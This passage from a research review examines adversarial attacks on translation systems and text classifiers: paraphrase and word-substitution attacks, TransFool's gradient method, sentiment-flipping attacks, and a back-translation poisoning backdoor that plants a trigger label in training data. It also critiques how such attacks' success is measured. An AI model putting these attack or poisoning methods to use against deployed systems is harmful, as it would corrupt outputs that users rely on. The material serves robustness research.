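| Pair | English | German | Czech | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security for the Afghan election | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Prostate surgery without radiotherapy | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

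If Chinese scores fall faster than English ones, S will be too high. Suppose a rewording lowers the English similarity to 0.90, and the score of a faithful Chinese translation against the reference falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The translation loss is 0.20, so S is 1.10 even though the system has made no mistake.

To correct this, Merkhofer and colleagues cut random fragments from the same set of sentences in every language and scored pairs of them. They then matched scores across languages by rank. For example, if 1% of the English pairs scored above 0.50 and 1% of the Chinese pairs scored above 0.20, a Chinese score of 0.20 would count as 0.50. This raised the two Chinese systems' average scores on the original sentences from about 27 to about 42 out of 100, and hardly changed the German and Czech ones.

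The table shows how many tests had an average S above 1.

| Attack | Tests | Uncalibrated, with reference | Uncalibrated, without | Calibrated, with reference | Calibrated, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, direct | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Paraphrases, transfer | 56 | 31 | 9 | 16 | 2 |
| Paraphrases chosen using all eight systems | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Paraphrases chosen using the seven other systems | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
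| Seq2Sick, direct | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seq2Sick, transfer | 56 | 16 | 20 | 3 | 8 |

Calibration made no difference to the direct paraphrase attacks, but it removed about half of the apparently successful transfers with a reference and most of those without one. The transfers it removed had seemed successful because the scales differed.

The direct attacks succeeded by modest margins. Average S ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 with a reference and from 1.04 to 1.20 without one. The transfers were much weaker. Even the two that succeeded without a reference barely passed, with an average S that rounds to 1.00. Merkhofer and colleagues found no pattern in which transfers worked. Attacks did not transfer better between similar systems, or even between the target languages of mBART, a multilingual model that uses the same internal values for all of them.

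A reference translation helps partly because the attacker can use it to tell which sentences to leave unchanged. With one, the direct attack had S above 1 on 65% of sentences and left the other 35% unchanged because it found no usable paraphrase. Without one, it attacked almost every sentence, with S above 1 on 66% and below 1 on 33%. An S below 1 means the rewording changed the source more than it damaged the translation.

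When attacks transferred without a reference, S was above 1 on 35% of sentences. Some of these translations may contain no new error, because even faithful translations will fall slightly above or below 1. But attacks on some sentences must have transferred well for the average to come so close to 1, and an attacker who cares about only one sentence may get lucky.

The attack was more likely to succeed when the attacker used several systems to choose the paraphrases, translating every candidate with each system and averaging the damage. This is not a transfer attack if the group includes the target, so leaving the target out is a fairer test. In that test, the attack without a reference succeeded against four of the eight systems. The margins were again tiny, with averages between 0.97 and 1.02, although Merkhofer and colleagues expect that adding more systems would help.

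Seq2Sick, the older attack in the last two rows, replaces words one at a time with embedding neighbours so that the translation shares fewer words with the reference. It often damaged the translation, but it usually changed the source more. Each sentence took about 300 queries and half a minute on a GPU.

Nobody rated whether these paraphrases were equivalent to the originals. The evaluation used chrF instead, for both the source sentences and the translations, and the attack chose its candidates with the same score that later measured its success. The results therefore show that direct attacks change the translation more than they change the source, but they don't give a valid success rate.

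### Translating back to check

Zhang and colleagues avoid the outdated reference by not using one. They translate the altered sentence, use a second system to translate the result back, and compare this with the altered sentence itself. If a rewording changes "Oregon" to "Quebec" and the translator handles it properly, "Quebec" comes back and the score stays high. The damage is

E = s(x, x̂) − s(x′, x̂′)

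where x̂ and x̂′ are the round-trip versions of the original and the altered sentence, and s is BLEU. This is the same procedure as back-translation for making paraphrases, but here any difference between the start and the end counts against the system.

They also built an attack that maximises E. It replaces 20% of the words, each with one of its ten nearest embedding neighbours. It first picks replacements greedily, then repeatedly undoes some and tries others. On average, it lowered the round-trip score by 92% for systems translating English into German and Russian, and by 96% for one translating Chinese into English. A simpler version, which picked random positions and then the most damaging neighbour for each, lowered it by 64% to 71%.

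These figures seem too high to reflect translation errors alone. If every fifth word comes back as a synonym, few four-word sequences still match, and BLEU drops sharply even though the sentence still makes sense. Some of the altered sentences also made no sense before they were translated. When other researchers later ran the attack on an English text about children affected by AIDS, it produced the phrase "affected by CPR_mannequins".

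The return translator can also mistranslate a correct output, which makes the first system look wrong. Or it can hide an error. For example, if the first system leaves a word untranslated, the return translator may copy it back unchanged, and the round trip looks perfect. Because the attack selects whatever lowers the round-trip score, it will find sentences that the return translator handles badly as readily as sentences that the first system handles badly.

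The Chinese experiments give a more specific reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues had trained the return translator further on the same collection of texts that they then attacked. It translated the human references back into Chinese with a BLEU score of 83, compared with 56 for the German return translator. It had probably memorized many of the original sentences, but the altered ones were not in its training data, so part of the measured damage may just be the loss of this advantage.

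A tester can reduce these problems by using a return translator that has never seen the test data, repeating the test with a second one, and reading the forward translations of the worst cases.

### TransFool

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, attack translators with gradients. TransFool looks for the altered sentence that minimises

L_adv + α · L_sim + β · L_LM

The first term is low when the system assigns a low probability to the words of the correct translation. The second is low when the replacement words have vectors similar to those of the originals, and the third is low when the sentence is fluent, as measured by a language model. α and β weight the second and third terms.

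The attack moves every word's vector a small step in the direction that lowers this total. It then replaces each vector with that of the nearest real word or word piece, which for most positions is still the original. It repeats this until the translation's BLEU score is at most 40% of its original value or it has taken 500 steps.

For the similarity term, TransFool uses vectors from a language model instead of the translator's own. With the translator's vectors, a sentence about enlisting drivers became one about enlisting "Disk drivers". For English-to-French translation, switching to the language model's vectors raised the average similarity of the altered sentences from 0.78 to 0.85 and barely changed the success rate.

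Sadrizadeh and colleagues count an attack as successful if BLEU, measured against the unchanged reference, falls below half its original value. The table gives the success rates for English-to-French translation. All three attacks used the gradients of Marian, an open translation system. For the other two targets, TransFool also checked the target's output to decide when to stop, whereas the older attacks reused the sentences they had made for Marian.

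| Target | TransFool | Embedding neighbours | Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marian | 69.4% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| mBART50 | 70.2% | 33.7% | 26.0% |
| Google Translate | 67.8% | 37.2% | 23.5% |

The older attacks did almost as much damage to systems that were not used to create them as to Marian. This is probably because the criterion counts legitimate changes in the translation as damage. If an attack replaces words with unrelated ones, any competent system will translate the new words, and its score against the old reference will fall. The result may therefore not contradict Merkhofer and colleagues, even though it looks like excellent transfer.

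TransFool's replacements are better, but many still change the meaning. Its main example is a sentence about the state most eager to test a new system for charging drivers. TransFool replaces "Oregon" with "Quebec", and Marian then leaves "the most eager" out of its translation. That omission is a real error, but the altered sentence is not a paraphrase of the original. In other examples, "outdated" becomes "clearer", and "Ms." becomes "Mr." before the same woman's name.

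Sadrizadeh and colleagues knew that some of the changes were legitimate and made several checks. One was a round-trip test scored with BLEURT, another metric trained on human ratings. The average similarity was 0.81 for the original sentences and 0.73 for the altered ones. The attack therefore caused errors, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect from a 69% success rate.

TransFool also reports a version of the attack that used BLEURT throughout. The source similarity was 0.64 and the translation loss was 0.56, which gives an S of 1.20. The attack would pass the test of Michel and colleagues by this measure, although nobody had calibrated the scores between English and French. With chrF, the translation loss in the main experiment was only 0.23, so the source similarity would have needed to exceed 0.77 for the attack to pass.

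In a human check of 90 sentences, TransFool's rewordings averaged about 68 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, which on the raters' scale meant roughly equivalent with some different details. Other raters judged the French translations from the successful attacks. They preferred the human reference translation of the original sentence to Marian's output, even as a translation of the altered sentence.

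### Attacks that change the sentiment of a translation

One way to avoid counting harmless differences is to look for a particular kind of serious error. In *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) look for rewordings that make a classifier assign the translation to a different class. For example, a negative film review might become positive in French. Their attack, ACT, needs no gradients. It uses TextFooler's replacements and search, but sends each candidate through the translator and then through a French classifier.

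ACT could succeed by fooling the classifier while the translation stays correct. To make this less likely, it requires the new translation to have a BLEU score below 0.4 against the old one, and the classifier to score the wrong class higher by a clear margin. A second classifier, not used in the attack, then determines whether the class has changed.

In one successful attack, "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" became "unflinchingly bleak and upsetting", which Marian translated into French meaning roughly "light and moving, endless". On one collection of film reviews, ACT changed the class of 40.2% of the French translations, compared with 10.2% for TransFool, 9.0% for embedding neighbours and 2.1% for Seq2Sick. Part of this lead is unsurprising, because the other attacks were not designed to change the class. But the results also show that a large fall in BLEU often leaves the overall message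 intact.

Again, the rewordings often changed the meaning of the source as well. An English classifier put only 72% of the altered reviews in the same class as the originals. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required ACT to keep the English text's class, its success rate fell to 33.9%, which is the better figure to quote.

They also asked French speakers to judge the sentiment of 80 translations from successful attacks. The paper reports that their judgements agreed with the original labels 71.3% of the time. Taken literally, this means that most of the translations had kept their sentiment and that ACT had fooled the classifiers. But the paper treats the figure as evidence that most of the translations had changed sentiment, so this check does not show how many of the successes were translation errors.

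ACT transferred fairly well to two other translation systems, one of which translated into German. Its altered film reviews changed the class of 25% of one system's translations and 32% of the other's.

### Testing online translators

The Google Translate results above show that public services are vulnerable, but not how many of the errors came from valid paraphrases. The Baidu and Bing tests have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues took the altered Chinese sentences they had made for their own systems, translated them into English with each service, and translated the English back into Chinese with their own return translator. The table shows the round-trip BLEU scores. Each range covers sentences made for two different systems.

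| Sentences | Baidu | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 38.2 |
| Altered at random positions | 19.6–20.0 | 17.1–17.6 |
| Altered by the full attack | 17.3–18.6 | 14.7–15.5 |

The scores for Baidu and Bing fell by more than half. The full attack did only slightly better than the simple one, although it had been much stronger against the systems it was designed for, so most of its careful search did not help here. The return translator had also been trained on the original sentences, which makes the falls look larger. Still, some of the errors were real. In one altered sentence, Baidu translated the chairperson of a convention as "the president of the National People's Congress".

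A developer who just wants to find errors in a service doesn't need paraphrases at all. He, Meister and Su (2020), in *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency*, rely on the fact that a noun phrase should usually have a similar translation wherever it appears. Their tool, Purity, works in four steps:

1. Use a parser to extract the noun phrases from a sentence.
2. Pair each phrase with the whole sentence, or with a longer phrase that contains it.
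3. Translate both texts.
4. Count the words in the short translation that are missing from the long one, and flag the pair if there are too many.

For example, Bing correctly translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" into Chinese, but it translated "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" as something like "Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie".

Pinjia He and colleagues ran Purity on 200 sentences from CNN. When they checked the pairs it flagged, 79% of those from Google Translate and 78% of those from Bing contained a real error. They found 123 wrong translations by Google and 142 by Bing. These counts include translations of phrases as well as whole sentences, so they are not error rates for the 200 sentences.

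This test needs no reference translation, and it avoids the problem of changed meaning because nobody rewrites the source. But it can't find an error that the service makes in both places, such as always using the wrong word for a technical term. The counts describe the two services as they were in 2020, and both have probably changed a great deal since then.

### Language models as translators

All the attack results above come from systems built only to translate, most of them released by 2020. Many people now translate with general language models, and the old success rates should not be applied to those models. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct.

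*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making test sentences harder, because the best translation systems now get nearly identical scores on the standard ones. The method uses Sentinel, a model that predicts from a source text how well systems will translate it. The gradient of this prediction shows which word replacements should make the text harder to translate. A beam search then tries these replacements, while a second model penalises bad grammar.

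Three translation models of different strengths translated 200 English texts into five languages. The translations were scored with xCOMET, a relative of COMET that can rate a translation without a reference translation. The average score was 0.93 for the original texts, 0.88 after paraphrasing and 0.82 after the full method.

The 0.82 does not measure the effect of paraphrases. In one example, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". Such a sentence is fine for a harder test, where it only has to make sense, but useless to an attacker who needs to keep the meaning. The fall to 0.88 is more relevant because it suggests that rewording can still lower translation quality, though we can't tell from an average whether a few translations became badly wrong or many became slightly worse.

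*Lius* (2026) gives a few examples from a model trained to follow translation instructions for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. The model often recovered the meaning of mistyped words, but it sometimes invented content when words were missing from the source. Typing errors and missing words are not paraphrases, but the invented content shows why testers should check translations for additions as well as omissions.

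These results do not show how often a paraphrase makes a language model mistranslate. GPT-5's failures on reworded questions are a reason to expect some translation errors, but answering a question is a different task from translating it.

The measurement problems still apply to language models, and one may be worse because a model can translate the same sentence differently each time. A tester should therefore translate the original several times to see how much the score varies without any attack. A drop within that range is not evidence that the paraphrase had any effect. For larger drops, someone who knows both languages should compare the translation with the paraphrased source.

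## Why poor translations make good attack candidates

Two independent claims link poor translation to more effective attacks. The first is that attack paraphrases generated by a poor back-translator cause more errors, whatever system is under test. The second is that a translation system is easier to attack if it already translates badly.

Poor translation can also make an attack look successful when it isn't, because a round-trip test may count the return translator's mistakes as the target model's. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (2022) reports such a case with Zhang and colleagues' method. Such false successes are measurement errors, so they support neither claim.

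### How a bad translation causes errors

A classifier trained on film reviews has seen many fluent sentences and few garbled ones, so its behaviour on garbled text is harder to predict. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, give examples of what Google Translate did to English reviews on the way through Chinese and back:

| Original | Back-translation |
|---|---|
| "even as lame horror flicks go, this is lame" | "Even if the horror movie of LA feet goes away, this is LA foot" |
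| "send this ill-conceived folly to sleep with the fishes" | "make this bad idea and sleep" |
| "demands too much of most viewers" | "Most viewers are required too much" |
| "Turned my finger green" | "Turn my fingers green" |

The first back-translation loses "lame", the word that shows the review is negative, and adds "LA foot", which a classifier will rarely have seen in a review. The second loses most of an idiom, and the third has odd syntax. All of these changes make the text less like the classifier's training data.

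Poor translations also move a review away from what the reviewer meant. Nobody could tell from "this is LA foot" that the film was bad, so a classifier that mislabels it has not meaningfully failed. "Turn my fingers green" is clumsy, but the complaint about cheap jewellery is still clear, so mislabelling it would be a valid failure.

A poor translator also gives the search more distinct candidates to choose from, because it tends to make different mistakes in different outputs. A good translator often returns the original sentence or something very close to it, and many of its outputs are duplicates.

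### What the raw success rate hides

Suppose an attacker back-translates sentences that the target handles correctly, using a good translator and a poor one. These counts are invented:

| | Good translator | Poor translator |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translations | 100 | 100 |
| Change the output | 15 | 45 |
| Change the output and keep the meaning | 9 | 15 |

The poor translator gives the attacker three times as many raw successes as the good translator, but less than twice as many valid ones (15 to 9). The gap narrows because two-thirds of the poor translator's apparent successes are bad paraphrases, compared with 40% of the good translator's.

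The advantage can reverse when the attacker has several candidates for each sentence. Suppose each sentence has ten independent candidates, each with the same chances as in the table.

| Result with ten candidates per sentence | Good translator | Poor translator |
|---|---|---|
| At least one changes the output | 80% | 99.7% |
| At least one changes the output and keeps the meaning | 61% | 80% |
| The first one that changes the output also keeps the meaning | 48% | 33% |

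The second row applies if a person checks every candidate that changes the output, and the poor translator is then the better choice. The third row applies if the program stops at the first change, as many attacks do. The poor translator nearly always produces a candidate that changes the output, but the first one is usually a bad paraphrase, so the good translator produces more valid errors.

An automatic check on meaning would give a result somewhere between these rows. The check by Ribeiro and colleagues calculates similarity in meaning from the translator's probabilities, so if the translator is poor, the check is likely to be poor as well.

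Word replacement shows a similar pattern. Among successful attacks on translators, TransFool's altered sentences were still similar in meaning to the originals. Sadrizadeh and colleagues do not count the sentences from the embedding-neighbour attack and Seq2Sick as valid, because these were neither similar in meaning nor fluent.

### Where poor translations still come from

Current language models translate well between widely used languages, but much worse when a language has little training text. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) translated 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each and back to English. Another language model compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passed if it kept at least 80 points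 out of 100.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.7% | 46.5% | 0.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the best model in the test. One low-resource chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the other through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. A single pivot would do less damage than four, and newer models may do better. Still, an attacker can get poor translations from a current system by choosing a language it handles badly.

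Pass rates also varied with the kind of text. Averaged over all the models and chains, informal English passed 30.8% of the time, compared with 61.5% for sentences that tested basic meaning. Reviews and tweets, which researchers often use to test classifiers, are therefore likely to come back from translation with more errors than formal prose.

The amount of training text is only a rough guide to a pivot's quality. *A Single Model Ensemble Framework for Neural Machine Translation using Pivot Translation* (2025) used NLLB to translate from Korean into Italian through four pivots. The two with fewer resources, Croatian and Ukrainian, had lower BLEU scores (12.3 and 12.0) than English (14.8) and Spanish (13.9). But Croatian scored slightly higher than Ukrainian despite having the fewest resources, and the Ukrainian route had a higher COMET score than the English one.

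The translator can matter more than the pivot language. Kopanov and Atanasova (2026), in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, translated 200 passages written by language models out and back ten times each. They used BLEU to measure how much of the wording survived and xCOMET to measure how much of the meaning survived. The table shows the scores after ten round trips through Bulgarian for the 100 passages written by Qwen 2.5.

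| Translator | Wording kept (BLEU) | Meaning kept (xCOMET) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Google Translate | 0.45 | 0.33 |

With GPT-4o mini, the meaning score stayed between 0.62 and 0.65 whether the pivot was Bulgarian, Russian or Chinese. With Google Translate, accessed through an unofficial program, it ranged from 0.29 for Russian to 0.39 for Chinese. Switching between these two translators always changed the score more than changing the pivot did.

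An attacker would normally use far fewer than ten round trips, but GPT-4o mini's meaning score was the same after one as after ten. xCOMET penalises some legitimate rewording, as Kopanov and Atanasova point out, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

Google Translate kept slightly more of the wording than GPT-5 nano but far less of the meaning, so a tester can't identify a poor translator by how much it rewords. GPT-5 nano would probably suit an attacker better, since it varies the wording more while preserving more of the meaning.

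### Looking for a direct test

To test whether poor back-translations cause more errors, a researcher could back-translate the same texts through the same pivot language with a good translator and a poor one. Each translator would supply the same number of candidates, and people would judge which of the candidates that caused errors had kept the original meaning. A literature search found no such experiment. Kopanov and Atanasova varied both the translator and the pivot language, but did not use the back-translations to attack a system.

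Li and colleagues came closest, although their attack begins during training. They back-translated about 30% of the training texts from one class and labelled them as another. The classifier learned to associate the style of back-translated text with the false label. At test time, the attacker tried to trigger that label by back-translating a new text. The table gives the success rate for each pivot and translator, with the BLEU score in brackets.

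| Texts | German, Google | Chinese, Google | Chinese, mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 69.0% (29.9) | 84.5% (14.9) | 80.5% (17.6) |
| News | 88.3% (22.7) | 95.1% (14.7) | 92.9% (19.6) |
| Amazon reviews | 92.8% (35.9) | 98.4% (25.0) | 97.1% (18.6) |
| Yelp reviews | 95.5% (32.5) | 98.7% (24.3) | 97.2% (13.4) |
| Full film reviews | 97.2% (33.9) | 98.8% (28.2) | 98.8% (7.8) |

With Google Translate, Chinese had a lower BLEU score than German and a higher success rate on all five collections. Li and colleagues suggest that Chinese is harder to translate because it is unrelated to English, so the round trip leaves clearer traces.

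Changing the translator gave mixed results. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, mBART had a lower BLEU score than Google but also a lower success rate. On full film reviews, its BLEU score was less than a third of Google's, yet the success rates were within a tenth of a point of each other. Both were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. mBART's low BLEU score may partly reflect missing text. In one published example, it reduced a long review of a Star Wars comic to a single sentence.

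These results show that a classifier can learn to recognise traces of translation, and that some pivots leave stronger traces than others. A classifier trained on clean data has not learned to link those traces to a label. It might still make more mistakes on poorly translated text, but this experiment does not test that.

### Seventy languages through Zulu

Lent ran the largest test of back-translation through a low-resource pivot. It covered 70 languages: 29 low-resource, 33 medium-resource and 8 high-resource. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 translated each text into Zulu and back. Lent chose Zulu partly because it is unrelated to almost all the other languages.

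For comparison, Lent used TextFooler without the filters that many languages lack. This version took replacement words from their neighbours in fastText vectors, which exist for 157 languages, and used a similarity cut-off of 0.6 instead of 0.7. It kept the first replacement that changed the label.

The targets were classifiers that sorted short texts by topic. The two datasets are small. Taxi1500 has 860 Bible verses per language for training, in six topics, and SIB200 has 701 sentences from Wikimedia sites, in seven topics. Lent trained over 3,000 classifiers and attacked only texts that a classifier had labelled correctly, about 134 on average.

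The classifiers were built on either monolingual or multilingual language models. The monolingual ones were Goldfish models, and Lent used versions trained on 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of text. The multilingual ones, mBERT, XLM-R and Glot500, each cover between 100 and 511 languages. The table gives success rates on SIB200 for the 45 languages that all the models cover, grouped by resource level.

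| Model | Zulu, low | Zulu, medium | Zulu, high | TextFooler, low | TextFooler, medium | TextFooler, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish 5 MB | 37% | 36% | 33% | 84% | 90% | 77% |
| Goldfish 10 MB | 33% | 32% | 30% | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| Goldfish 100 MB | 18% | 19% | 14% | 56% | 54% | 43% |
| Goldfish 1 GB | 15% | 17% | 12% | 50% | 45% | 34% |
| mBERT | 34% | 23% | 14% | 57% | 50% | 45% |
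| XLM-R base | 14% | 15% | 11% | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| XLM-R large | 13% | 15% | 11% | 39% | 34% | 26% |
| Glot500 | 14% | 14% | 11% | 42% | 45% | 33% |

On the Bible verses, back-translation succeeded 14% to 40% of the time and TextFooler 52% to 85%. However, TextFooler could try many replacements for each text, while back-translation had only one attempt. Lent warns that tests relying on simple machine translation may underestimate how vulnerable a system is.

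In the table, back-translation succeeded more often on low-resource languages than on high-resource ones. Poor translations may explain some of this difference, since NLLB probably translates low-resource languages less well, but at least part of it probably comes from the classifiers. TextFooler, which involves no translation, also succeeded more often on low-resource languages, and its gap was usually larger. mBERT had the widest gap for back-translation (34% on low-resource languages against 14% on high-resource ones), and its ordinary accuracy was also lower on the low-resource languages (78% against 86%).

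XLM-R large allows a fairer comparison because its accuracy on SIB200 was 88% or 89% at all three resource levels. Back-translation succeeded on 13% of texts in low-resource languages, 15% in medium-resource ones and 11% in high-resource ones. The rates for Bible verses followed the same order, at 20%, 23% and 18%. If translation quality has an effect here, it is small. Lent did not measure that quality or try a second pivot, so the study can't show whether there is an effect.

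It also doesn't show how many of the errors were valid. Lent asked speakers of eight languages to check ten SIB200 texts each, all altered by TextFooler. They judged that 75 of the 80 still belonged to the original topic, but that only 29 were both fluent and grammatical. Keeping the topic is a weak test of validity, because a sentence about science is still about science if a replacement reverses its meaning, and the checkers did find antonyms among the replacements. Nobody checked the back-translations, so their rates are not corrected for invalid texts.

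### Are poor translators easier to attack?

Lent's results show that weak classifiers are easier to attack. In the high-resource languages, the smallest Goldfish model had 42% ordinary accuracy on SIB200 and the largest had 89%. Back-translation succeeded 33% of the time against the smallest model and 12% against the largest, while TextFooler succeeded 77% and 34% of the time. The attacks used only texts that the classifier had got right, so the smallest model's ordinary mistakes do not explain the gap.

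The pattern has exceptions. Glot500 had an accuracy of 80%, lower than the largest Goldfish model, but was no easier to attack. Three models trained on smaller groups of languages did not consistently resist attacks better than single-language models of similar size.

The best available evidence for translation is Merkhofer and colleagues' test of eight systems. The table compares each system's chrF score on the original sentences with its average S when the attack targeted it directly without a reference translation. The calibrated score adjusts for differences between languages. The last column is a rough estimate of how many calibrated points each system lost under attack.

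| System | Original chrF | Calibrated chrF | Average S | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Facebook | 63.9 | 63.3 | 1.07 | 9 |
| German, OPUS | 60.0 | 59.3 | 1.08 | 9 |
| German, mBART | 58.2 | 57.5 | 1.07 | 8 |
| Czech, OPUS | 54.8 | 55.3 | 1.08 | 8 |
| Czech, mBART | 53.9 | 54.5 | 1.06 | 7 |
| German, Allen | 46.7 | 45.7 | 1.20 | 13 |
| Chinese, mBART | 27.9 | 42.6 | 1.04 | 5 |
| Chinese, OPUS | 26.1 | 41.1 | 1.08 | 6 |

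The weakest German system, Allen, was by far the most vulnerable. It was also the most vulnerable when the attacker had reference translations, with an S of 1.27 compared with 1.10 to 1.14 for the others. But the two Chinese systems had lower scores than Allen, even after calibration, and were no easier to attack than the rest. Excluding Allen, there is no sign that poor systems are more vulnerable.

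The definition of S also favours the claim, because it makes a weak system look more vulnerable than a strong one when both lose the same number of points. Merkhofer and colleagues divide each loss by the system's original score so that they can compare systems that start from different levels. A loss of 10 points therefore counts as 0.21 for a system that starts at 46.7 and 0.16 for one that starts at 63.9.

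This accounts for part of Allen's result. Subtracting the source similarity from S gives the average relative loss, which is 1.20 − 0.92 = 0.28 for Allen and 1.07 − 0.93 = 0.14 for Facebook's system. Multiplying each loss by the system's calibrated score gives about 13 points for Allen and 9 for Facebook. Allen's loss is twice as large in relative terms but only about 1.4 times as large in points. Points are not a perfectly fair measure either, because a translation that is already bad can lose fewer of them.

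Allen may have problems that other weak systems do not share. Its translation of the sentence about The Times, which it turned into "The Times is an American actress", was already faulty before the attack. It left "in danger" in English and ended in repeated fragments of "whistle-blowers". Those fragments contained stray @ signs, which some programs use to mark where they have split a word, so some of the errors may come from how the text was prepared for the system.

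Most of Allen's extra vulnerability appeared only when the attacker could search using Allen's own translations. If Allen were fragile in general, paraphrases chosen for other systems should have damaged it too. Without a reference, paraphrases chosen for any one other system gave an average S of 0.98 to 1.00 on Allen, about the same as on other targets. When the attacker chose paraphrases using all seven other systems, Allen was again the most affected, but S was only 1.02. Merkhofer and colleagues saw no link between a system's relative performance and how well attacks transferred to it.

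A better test would attack several versions of one translator, each trained on a different amount of text, as Lent did with the Goldfish classifiers. That would separate the effect of quality from the effects of language and design, which also vary across these eight systems. Until then, a tester should not treat a high score on ordinary text as a sign of safety. Facebook's system had the best score of the eight, but the direct attack still damaged its translations more than it changed the source.

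## Whether people notice the paraphrase

A paraphrase that causes an error may still fail as an attack if someone notices it. A reader who has the original can see every change and only has to decide whether the changes matter. A reader who sees only the altered text has to rely on odd wording, unclear meaning or a poor fit with the surrounding text. An automatic filter usually has no original either, and relies on statistical patterns such as unlikely word sequences.

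Some observers notice a change that others miss. Anyone with Shakespeare's sonnet at hand will see that "winter's day" is wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the poem has no reason to suspect it. A spelling checker will flag "gaced" for "graced" in a film review, while a person would probably take it for a typo.

### An early test with five raters

Lei and colleagues ran a small human study of their joint sentence and word attack. Five people each saw 60 texts, half original and half altered. They labelled each text (real or fake news, for example) and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a person had written it. The labels below are majority votes.

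| Texts | Correct labels, original | Correct labels, altered | Human-written rating, original | Human-written rating, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70% | 50% | 3.06 | 3.13 |
| Emails | 80% | 80% | 3.23 | 3.10 |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 1.93 | 2.10 |

The news row can't support Lei and colleagues' conclusion that the altered texts were coherent and faithful to the originals. With two possible labels, guessing would get 50% right, and the raters did little better than that on the originals. If the 60 texts were evenly divided, each percentage rests on ten texts, and someone guessing would get at least seven right about 17% of the time. People often can't tell real news from fake just by reading it, so this task is a poor test of whether the rewording kept the meaning.

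The Yelp labels are better evidence, because one-star and five-star reviews are easy to tell apart. But raters gave the genuine Yelp reviews an average of only 1.93 for seeming human-written. Either the raters distrusted real reviews or some of them misread the scale.

### Readers who have the original

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced a word-replacement attack that uses a genetic algorithm, and reported that people still labelled the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues retested this attack alongside TextFooler. They took 100 successful examples for each attack and dataset, and ten crowd workers compared each example with its original, with the differences highlighted. On a scale from 1 to 5 for whether the changes preserved the meaning, the genetic attack averaged 2.70, lower than TextFooler's 3.28.

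On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer for a given pair, so a study with two or three raters per text could easily get a different result.

Later work supported one of the two claims from 2018 better than the other. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a survey of 378 people that included a faster version of the same attack. Readers gave its altered reviews the correct label 84.2% of the time, not significantly below the 88.8% for unaltered reviews. But a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive, and when readers saw both versions, they rated how well the altered one kept the meaning at only 2.67 out of 4.

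Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text*, tested back-translation itself. They edited sentences from scientific abstracts and Reddit posts in six ways, then collected 14,400 judgements from native English speakers who worked in AI research. In one task, the judges saw the original and chose which of two edits was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw two versions of a sentence in context and chose the one that looked more machine-altered. Sometimes one of the two was the original, but nobody told the judges which.

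| Edit | Chosen as closer in meaning: science | Chosen as closer in meaning: Reddit | Looked less altered than the original: science | Looked less altered than the original: Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 74% | 64% | 4% | 3% |
| Round trip through Portuguese | 55% | 57% | 21% | 10% |
| Syntax-controlled paraphrase | 17% | 18% | 2% | 6% |

The last two columns would show 50% if the judges could not tell an edit from the original. None of the edits came close. Back-translation did much better than replacing a single word, even though the single replacement preserved more of the meaning. One badly chosen word stands out, whereas a translation system rewrites the whole sentence, so the result tends to read smoothly.

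Iyyer and colleagues' syntax-controlled paraphraser did badly on both counts, perhaps partly because its training data included film subtitles, which are very different from scientific abstracts.

Many recent attacks use a language model instead of a human reader to compare the two texts. *SPARTA* (2025), a paper on attacking systems that find objects in images from a written description, checked such a model's judgments by hand on 310 pairs of original and altered descriptions. The model had wrongly rejected only four of the 100 pairs to which it gave a middling score. Most of its errors were among the pairs with the top score, where it had accepted texts that were not paraphrases. Some of the accepted texts were so long or abstract that they resembled riddles.

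### Readers who see only the altered text

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues is the broadest study of this situation. They used nine word-replacement attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, never two versions of the same one. For each review, participants gave the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They compared altered text with the original only at the end. The table shows five of the attacks.

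| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
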